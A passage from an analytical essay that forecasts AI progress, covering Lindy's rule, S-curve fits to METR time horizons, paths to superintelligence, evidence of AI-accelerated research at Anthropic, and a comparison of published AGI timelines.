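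Gott's argument implies that if we guess, at every age of every person's life, that they will live as long again, half of the guesses will be too low and half too high. But nearly all the guesses for small children will be too low, and all those for 90-year-olds will be too high. The rule's errors can therefore balance overall while the rule is useless for anyone whose age we know.

Ord gives a better reason to use it for discoveries. Suppose a large advance has a constant chance k of arriving in any short period, but we don't know k and consider every value from 0 to some maximum K equally likely. The chance that none arrives in t years is the average of e^(−kt) over those values:

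(1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt) ≈ 1/(Kt)

The approximation holds once Kt is large. To find the chance of waiting another s years after t years without an advance, we divide the value at t + s by the value at t, which gives t/(t + s) again. In this version, nothing about the field changes as the years pass; we only learn that the rate is probably low. If we were sure the rate couldn't be below some minimum, the rule would gradually stop applying.

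### Harder discoveries and more researchers

The rate may not be constant, though. The easy discoveries usually come first, so the next breakthrough as big as the Transformer could take longer than the last. Alexander answers that fields attract more researchers as they grow, which tends to keep the time between advances roughly constant. AI has gained researchers unusually fast, and AI systems are starting to help with the research, so he expects progress to be faster than Lindy's rule implies and treats the rule as an upper bound on the wait.

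Ord's method lets us check how much this matters. If the rate changes as a power of the time since the last advance, the chance of another within s years becomes

1 − (t/(t + s))^α

where α is one more than that power. For the Transformer, with t = 9, the results are:

| Rate of large advances since 2017 | α | Chance within three years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to time | 2 | 44% | 3.7 years |
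| Constant | 1 | 25% | 9 years |
| Falls with the square root of time | ½ | 13% | 27 years |

Alexander's upper bound therefore holds only if extra researchers more than make up for harder problems. He may be right, but we can't establish it by counting researchers, because we don't know how quickly the problems get harder. If the rate of breakthroughs is growing exponentially, as it might if AI takes over much of the research, Lindy's rule no longer applies and the wait could be much shorter than any of these figures.

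AGI may also need several advances. *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* quotes the investor Paul Graham, who found that people inside the industry believe both that AGI needs several new discoveries and that these will arrive, judging by the past rate. With a constant but unknown rate, the chance of at least n large advances within s years is

(s/(t + s))ⁿ

The chance of two advances as large as the Transformer is 6% within three years and 25% within nine, and the median wait is about 22 years. Eliezer Yudkowsky guessed in 2021 that AGI might need two to four big insights. The chance of four advances that large within nine years is 6%. Graham's insiders could still be right if the discoveries they have in mind are smaller, like those of 2022 and 2024.

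### From invention to use

Five years passed between the Transformer and ChatGPT. If the next method takes as long to develop, even a discovery in 2027 wouldn't matter much until 2032. Alexander replies that most of those five years went into building larger models, and that the computing power for them now exists. A company willing to bet on a new method invented in 2030 could quickly train a very large model with it.

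Reasoning models support this reply, since o3's large gain on the ARC-AGI puzzles came only three months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. But reasoning was added to existing language models and trained on the same chips. A method that had to process its data in order, or that learned mainly from robots, couldn't use today's data centres as well. Companies might also hesitate to pay for a large experiment if the method's advantage appeared only at scale.

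Alexander also claims that a new method would resume the trend where the old one stopped. He argues that companies have little reason to risk money on alternatives while larger Transformers keep getting better. If those gains stopped, they would spend a few months trying the proposals they already have, and progress would then continue at about the old rate. Forecasters could then extend today's trend without knowing which method would sustain it.

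Readers of Astral Codex Ten disagreed about how much effort companies are holding back. Several thought the missing method was continual learning. One argued that companies would find continual learning much more attractive if their current approach began to yield less progress. Another pointed out that companies are in a race and must already be working on every promising idea. If so, a stall would prompt less new effort than Alexander expects, and it could last much longer than a few months.

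Language-modelling scores showed no visible jump when the Transformer arrived, which gives his claim some support. But on most of Epoch AI's measures, reasoning models brought a jump and faster progress afterwards. A new method can therefore change the rate of progress as well as preserve it, but one may not be ready when the old method stops producing gains.

### The dispute over S-curves

Exponential growth can't go on forever, so many people expect AI's progress to level off in an S-curve. In another essay from May 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander agrees that this must happen eventually but denies that anyone can assume it is happening now. ("Sigmoid" is the technical name for an S-curve.)

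The difficulty is that the early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. On the standard S-curve, a quantity h with a ceiling H grows at the rate

r × (1 − h/H)

where r is its initial growth rate. At 10% of the ceiling, it is still growing at 90% of that rate. If AI's time horizon were in that position, its doubling time would have lengthened only from 3.6 months to 4, a change far too small to detect in METR's data, even though the horizon would stop growing before its fourth further doubling. By the time the growth rate has halved, only one doubling is left.

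The air speed record did level off. It rose through several generations of engine, each of which improved and then reached its limits. The record stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for anything faster. Alexander contrasts this with cases where forecasters predicted a levelling-off too soon. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly predicted that the growth in new solar power would flatten, but that growth continued. The United Nations made the same mistake about falling birth rates, which kept falling in many countries.

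His main example is about AI. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The best fit put the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at that point, and the best models of the time had horizons of roughly two hours, so the fit implied a ceiling of very roughly four hours.

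By then METR had already measured a longer horizon. Cotra notes that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in mid-January 2026, but it isn't among the 15 models. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Its margin of error is wide, but even the lower end, 5.3 hours, is above the implied ceiling. Nguyen and Fithian reproduced METR's chart and found that it still showed exponential growth up to Claude Mythos in May.

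The fit went wrong partly because of how Ge and colleagues measured error. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so a twofold error counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted their simple S-curve by minimising the squared error in the horizons themselves. A 10% error on a two-hour horizon is 12 minutes, while a tenfold error on GPT-2's two-second horizon is only 18 seconds, which counts 1,600 times less once squared. A handful of models from 2025 therefore determined nearly the whole curve. An S-curve also has three adjustable constants, while an exponential has two. The extra constant helps it fit old data but doesn't necessarily improve its predictions.

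Ge and colleagues also proposed a more careful model, which Alexander's example doesn't address. It treats an AI system's time horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. They estimated that the base-model curve passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that the reasoning curve would reach its own in June 2026. The combined forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattened.

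The second half of 2026 was therefore the real test of this model, which has done badly so far. On METR's tasks, progress has been faster than even the exponential trend that the Wharton team thought too optimistic. If horizons had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's, as on METR's original trend, they would have reached about 13 hours by September. GPT-6 Astra's was about 40 hours. This comparison is rough because METR has since changed its tasks. Growth is also slower on the work that OpenAI gives its own agents, according to Naam.

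Ge and colleagues were more cautious than this record suggests. They called continued exponential growth plausible, admitted that they had tested their curves only on the data used to fit them, and said they aimed to show how fragile the existing forecasts were. The version for the International Conference on Machine Learning has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but an almost identical abstract.

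Their model also partly resembles Alexander's picture of successive paradigms. They prove that if several technologies multiply each other's effects and mature one after another, the total can keep growing steeply until the last of them levels off. Growth after that depends on whether someone finds another advance as large as reasoning, and they leave that question to people who know the field. Alexander assumes by default that someone probably will in time, while they think we shouldn't count on it.

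One objection is that Alexander chose his examples knowing how they turned out. A list of people who extended a trend too far would be just as easy to write. That list could include anyone who assumed in 2009 that Spain's economy would keep growing at its earlier pace, which was badly wrong about the next ten years. A fair test would need trends chosen without regard to how they ended, and Alexander doesn't offer one. His examples show that people often predict the end of a trend too early, but we can't use them to estimate how often.

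He doesn't claim that the trend will last indefinitely. For someone who knows nothing about what drives it, he recommends Lindy's rule. If rapid improvement began in 2019, it had lasted seven years when he wrote, so the rule gives a median of seven more years and a 2/9 (22%) chance that it ends within two. Counting from the first reasoning models in 2024 would raise that chance to 50%. He says that someone with a view about the causes should model them and explain why other people's models are wrong.

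*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 results, makes a forecast of that kind. Horizons had begun to grow about tenfold a year, and the post predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Its reason was that developers could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but not once it made up a sizeable share of all compute. Growth had not slowed by September 2026, with horizons still doubling every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year.

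## If the trends continue, how much more progress follows?

AI could keep improving after it matches people, so a small remaining distance to AGI doesn't mean that little progress is left. The length of task that GPT-6 Astra can do would have to double 5.6 more times to reach work that takes a person a year. We can use that number to estimate when AI will get there, but not how far it will go afterwards.

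Genewein and colleagues reserve the term artificial superintelligence for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts have only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence and let it solve the problem.

Ten thousand experts would put in about 200 million hours over those ten years. Treated as a single task, that is 22 doublings beyond GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours, about four times as many as remain to a work year. By this measure, AI has covered 42% of the doublings between GPT-2 and superintelligence, compared with 74% of those between GPT-2 and a work year. The conversion is crude, because the experts would divide up the work and copies of an AI could too, but it shows how the share covered depends on the end point.

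Effective compute gives a similar result. If it grows tenfold a year for another decade, it will grow by ten more factors of ten, compared with nearly 13 since the 2017 Transformer. Tom Davidson's best guess for the compute needed to automate all cognitive tasks is 6.3 factors of ten away. At that rate, AI would pass that point in 2033 and gain another 3.7 factors of ten by the end of 2036.

Some of this growth would make AI cheaper and more common instead of more intelligent. With ten billion times as much effective compute, companies could run about ten billion copies of today's models for each one they run now. In another scenario that Genewein and colleagues consider, spending on chips stops growing, but better hardware and software still cut the cost of a fixed piece of AI work about fourfold a year. Work that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $250,000 in six years and $1,000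 in ten. They call this "cognitive industrialization", and it could happen even if the best models never improved. The savings would be smaller if most useful work came to need much larger models, or if attackers and defenders in computer security kept buying more AI to outdo each other.

### Routes past the human level

Genewein and colleagues describe four ways in which AI could get from AGI to superintelligence, several of which could happen at once. One is to scale up the methods that produced AGI. More hardware can give a machine a larger working memory and let it think faster, whereas the size of a person's brain is fixed. Another is to find a new method, as developers did with the Transformer.

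Superintelligence might instead come from a large group of AIs, none of which is superintelligent alone. A developer can copy an excellent AI along with everything it has learned, which a company can't do with an excellent engineer. If the copies work on different problems, the developer can combine the changes to their weights so that each copy benefits from what the others learned. The fourth route is recursive improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI.

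Each route faces possible obstacles. If every further step in ability took ten times as much compute, scaling would bring only steady progress. A group of near-identical copies may share the same blind spots. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep concepts partly because they communicate so slowly. Someone who can speak only a few words a second has to compress what they know. A machine that exchanges data far faster may never need such concepts, and so may not learn to form them. Models pick up many human concepts from human text, but Genewein and colleagues aren't sure whether this solves the problem.

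They still consider it unlikely that AI will level off near the human level, especially if we count groups of AIs. The theoretical upper limit, which they call universal AI, is an agent with the best possible average performance across all tasks a computer could pose, weighted toward simpler tasks. Computers can only approximate this agent. Physical limits would also constrain a superintelligence, which might still be unable to cure ageing, for example.

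### Constant, accelerating and slowing progress

The time AI takes to reach any of these points depends on the pace as well as the distance. Suppose the next doubling in task length takes d months and each later one takes q times as long as the one before. The time for n doublings is

T = d × (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q)

or simply d × n if the pace is constant and q is 1. With d at the recent 3.6 months, the waiting times from September 2026 are:

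| Pace | Work month (2.1 doublings) | Work year (5.6 doublings) | 40-year career (11 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 7 months | 16 months | 25 months |
| Constant | 7 months | 20 months | 39 months |
| Each doubling 20% longer | 8 months | 32 months | 115 months |

AI could do tasks that take a person a work year in January 2028 if progress accelerated, in May 2028 if the pace stayed constant, and in May 2029 if it slowed. At the constant pace, doubling the end point to two work years would add only 3.6 months. The pace matters even more for distant end points, such as tasks that take a whole career, which would be about two years away if progress accelerated and nearly ten if it slowed.

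We can't yet tell which path we are on. The next two doublings would take 6.8 months on the accelerating path and 7.9 on the slowing one. That one-month difference is too small to detect when the margin of error for a single model is often a factor of two, or one doubling. In the title of their November update, Kinniment and colleagues at METR describe abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

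The accelerating path can't continue forever. If every doubling took 10% less time than the last, infinitely many would fit into 36 months, and task length would become infinite in September 2029. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and the term "singularity" in discussions of AI comes from it. Genewein and colleagues expect obstacles to slow such growth long before that point and turn it into an S-curve. Nobody knows when those obstacles would start to matter, and AI could already be far past the human level when they do.

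### Is progress speeding up?

The most detailed evidence comes from an 11-week study that METR conducted at Anthropic from August to October 2026. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

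The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give speedups of 1.1 to 2.9 times.

Across all developers, the factor is only 1.4. METR suggests that the data may understate the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate its later improvement. Alternatively, other companies may train their models more closely for the tests. Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and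 otherwise no change in pace. That explanation is much harder to defend when the internal models are included.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Readers can't properly check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

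The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI's contribution is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, thought Anthropic had crossed it.

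On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes its reason as "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner explains that both statements can be true because the first is about a single model and the second is about where Anthropic's research is heading.

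None of this shows that progress will keep accelerating. METR compared the average pace in two periods, and a pace that doubled once and then stayed constant would look much the same as one that is still rising. The 3.6-month doubling time is based on recent models, so it probably already includes much of the speed-up at Anthropic and shouldn't be halved to account for it.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By its own figures, it is roughly on course. If its agents' odds of finishing research tasks unaided keep growing as they did between March and October 2026, the agents will complete about 90% of tasks that take two to eight hours by early 2028. But that projection is based on only two estimates for each task length, and people would still have to choose the tasks and do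 research that takes longer than a day.

### How AI speeds up AI research

Researchers use AI to write code, run experiments and analyse the results, so they find better methods sooner. Those methods produce more capable AI, which speeds up the researchers further. But the easiest improvements tend to come first, so later ones take more work.

Suppose each doubling in task length lets a laboratory do *a* times as much research per month, and the next doubling takes *b* times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes *b*/*a* times as long as the previous one. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 1.8, each takes 10% less time, as on the accelerating path. If *b* is 2.4, each takes 20% longer. Fairly small changes in either number can therefore turn acceleration into a slowdown. Genewein and colleagues describe the same two opposing effects, the help AI gives and the growing difficulty of the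 research, and warn that it is hard to measure early on which is stronger.

Cotra estimates that Anthropic's researchers would have to be working 2 to 3 times as fast to double the pace of the company's overall progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, better methods have to supply the whole increase. For example, if methods normally improve threefold a year and training compute grows 3.75-fold, methods must improve about 3.2 times as fast to double the growth rate of effective compute (measured on a logarithmic scale). If methods normally improve sixfold a year, the factor is 2.7.

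The researchers' own work has to speed up by more than that, because finding better methods also takes compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

A company needs four to nine times as much labour to get two to three times the output from the same compute. Cotra raises the labour estimate to about ten times because the easiest ideas have gone after several months at the faster pace. Anthropic's staff, when asked informally, estimated their speed-up at about 12 times.

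Cotra compares this to a researcher who gets ten days of work done each day. Hiring ten times as many people wouldn't have the same effect, because they would have to coordinate and wait for each other. If the speed-up grows as models improve, progress could accelerate quickly. Cotra calculates that, under a naive extrapolation, superintelligence would arrive within a year.

The evidence for such a large speed-up is weaker than the close match between 10 and 12 suggests. The 12 is the staff's own impression, and people are often poor judges of how much a tool helps them. The 10 depends on Cotra's assumptions about how labour and compute combine. Anthropic reported that each contributor added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) concludes from this that AI coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output,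 provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

### What could weaken the loop

Anthropic would need more compute for experiments to make full use of faster researchers. In the example where each doubling took 10% less time, this was because the laboratory could do twice as much research after each doubling but needed only 1.8 times as much for the next. If AI doubles only the labour and compute for experiments stays the same, research output rises by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. Each doubling then takes 27% longer than the last, even though the researchers keep getting faster.

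In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that companies have a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments as AI makes their researchers more productive. Accounting for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, compared with METR's 80%. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but compute for experiments is a separate part of the budget.

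Both estimates could be useful, because AI's help and the extra compute each make the other more valuable. If Anthropic bought the compute because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, AI also contributed to that purchase. The difference between the estimates matters most for forecasts, because if much of the speed-up came from new chips, it can continue only as long as Anthropic keeps getting more of them. Those chips need power, and a tenfold speed-up in coding wouldn't make building power stations ten times as fast.

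Some experiments also take a long time whatever the budget. If a researcher needs to know how a model behaves after three months of training, an AI might write the training program in an hour instead of a week, but the training would still take three months. Small experiments can replace some long ones, but not for ideas that, like the Transformer, show their full advantage only at scale. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that faster programming mostly shifts the delay to waiting for hardware and checking results.

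Work that AI can't do limits the speed-up in a similar way. If AI makes a share f of a project k times as fast and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If AI makes 90% of the work on a project ten times as fast, the whole project finishes 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did that 90% instantly, the project would finish at most 10 times as fast, because the other 10% would take as long as before. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Anthropic's researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

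*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further in the coming year. But Anthropic redacted the details of METR's analysis, so outsiders can't judge how thorough it was. Even if no bottleneck appears within a year, one could still appear before end points that are several years away.

### What current forecasts predict

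Published forecasts for advanced AI range from 2027 to 2040, but they are often about different events:

| Forecast | Event | Date | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Todd | AI does nearly all of Anthropic's research | End of 2027 | Automation at Anthropic keeps growing as it has |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A company target, not a median forecast |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | An AI company would rather lose its programmers than its AI | Mid-2028 (median) | Growth in task length leads to full automation of coding |
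| Dwarkesh Patel | AI matches the best AI researchers | Within a couple of years | AI research follows the same course as mathematics |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Better AI research leads to progress everywhere |
| Thomas Kwa | AI does 99% of AI research | About 2032 (median) | People still do whatever AI can't |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) | Research alone can't remove the other obstacles quickly |

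Todd, who writes about AI and careers, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data. The projection, which Mowshowitz quotes, includes Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027. It extends one company's trend and does not account for tasks that may be harder to automate than those AI has taken over so far.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. In that update, Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder wouldn't have to be AGI, because it could write excellent programs and still be poor at choosing research questions or running a shop.

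The group's original model relied on METR's time horizons, but it is unclear what horizon would make every programmer replaceable. The group now gives more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. In the summer of 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast, so the gain was 1 times their speed without AI. He thought this gain was doubling every five months and would need to reach 19, which would make programmers 20 times as fast. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. This agrees with his earlier median, which is some reassurance, but his own judgement went into both. The group's forecasts also assume that no government or company deliberately slows development.

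Patel, a technology podcast host, used to think superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he said AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind. The comparison with mathematics is encouraging for the parts of AI research that a computer can check, such as making a program run faster. It is weaker where the result depends on a long training run or on judging which question to ask. His date for expertise in every field also requires progress in subjects where results take far longer to check than a proof does.

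Kwa's forecast comes from a deliberately simple model he published in February 2026. The model assumes that AI takes over a growing share of research tasks as effective compute increases, while people do the rest. When AI has automated half the work, the other half still takes human time, which limits the speed-up. He built the model before METR's assessment of Anthropic, so his date may now be too late.

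Erdil is more sceptical about a rapid acceleration but doesn't rule one out. In a debate on Patel's podcast in November 2026, Erdil gave a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil has argued that AI progress depends on much more than clever researchers, including compute, data and experience from use throughout the economy. On that view, automating a laboratory's programmers would speed up only one of the inputs to progress.

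Kokotajlo and Erdil could both be right about their dates. AI might replace programmers in 2028 and take another 12 years to automate everything else, especially if that includes physical work. They disagree about how quickly the first step would lead to the second. The gap could be a year or two if AI researchers can rapidly invent methods that work in every field, but it could easily be a decade if each field needs its own data, equipment and slow tests.

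We can check some of these forecasts soon. If people still choose most of Anthropic's research projects in the summer of 2027, Todd's extrapolation was too fast, but that would be little evidence about Kwa's date or Erdil's. If Claude is leading the research by then, the date for full automation will depend much more on how quickly laboratories can run experiments.
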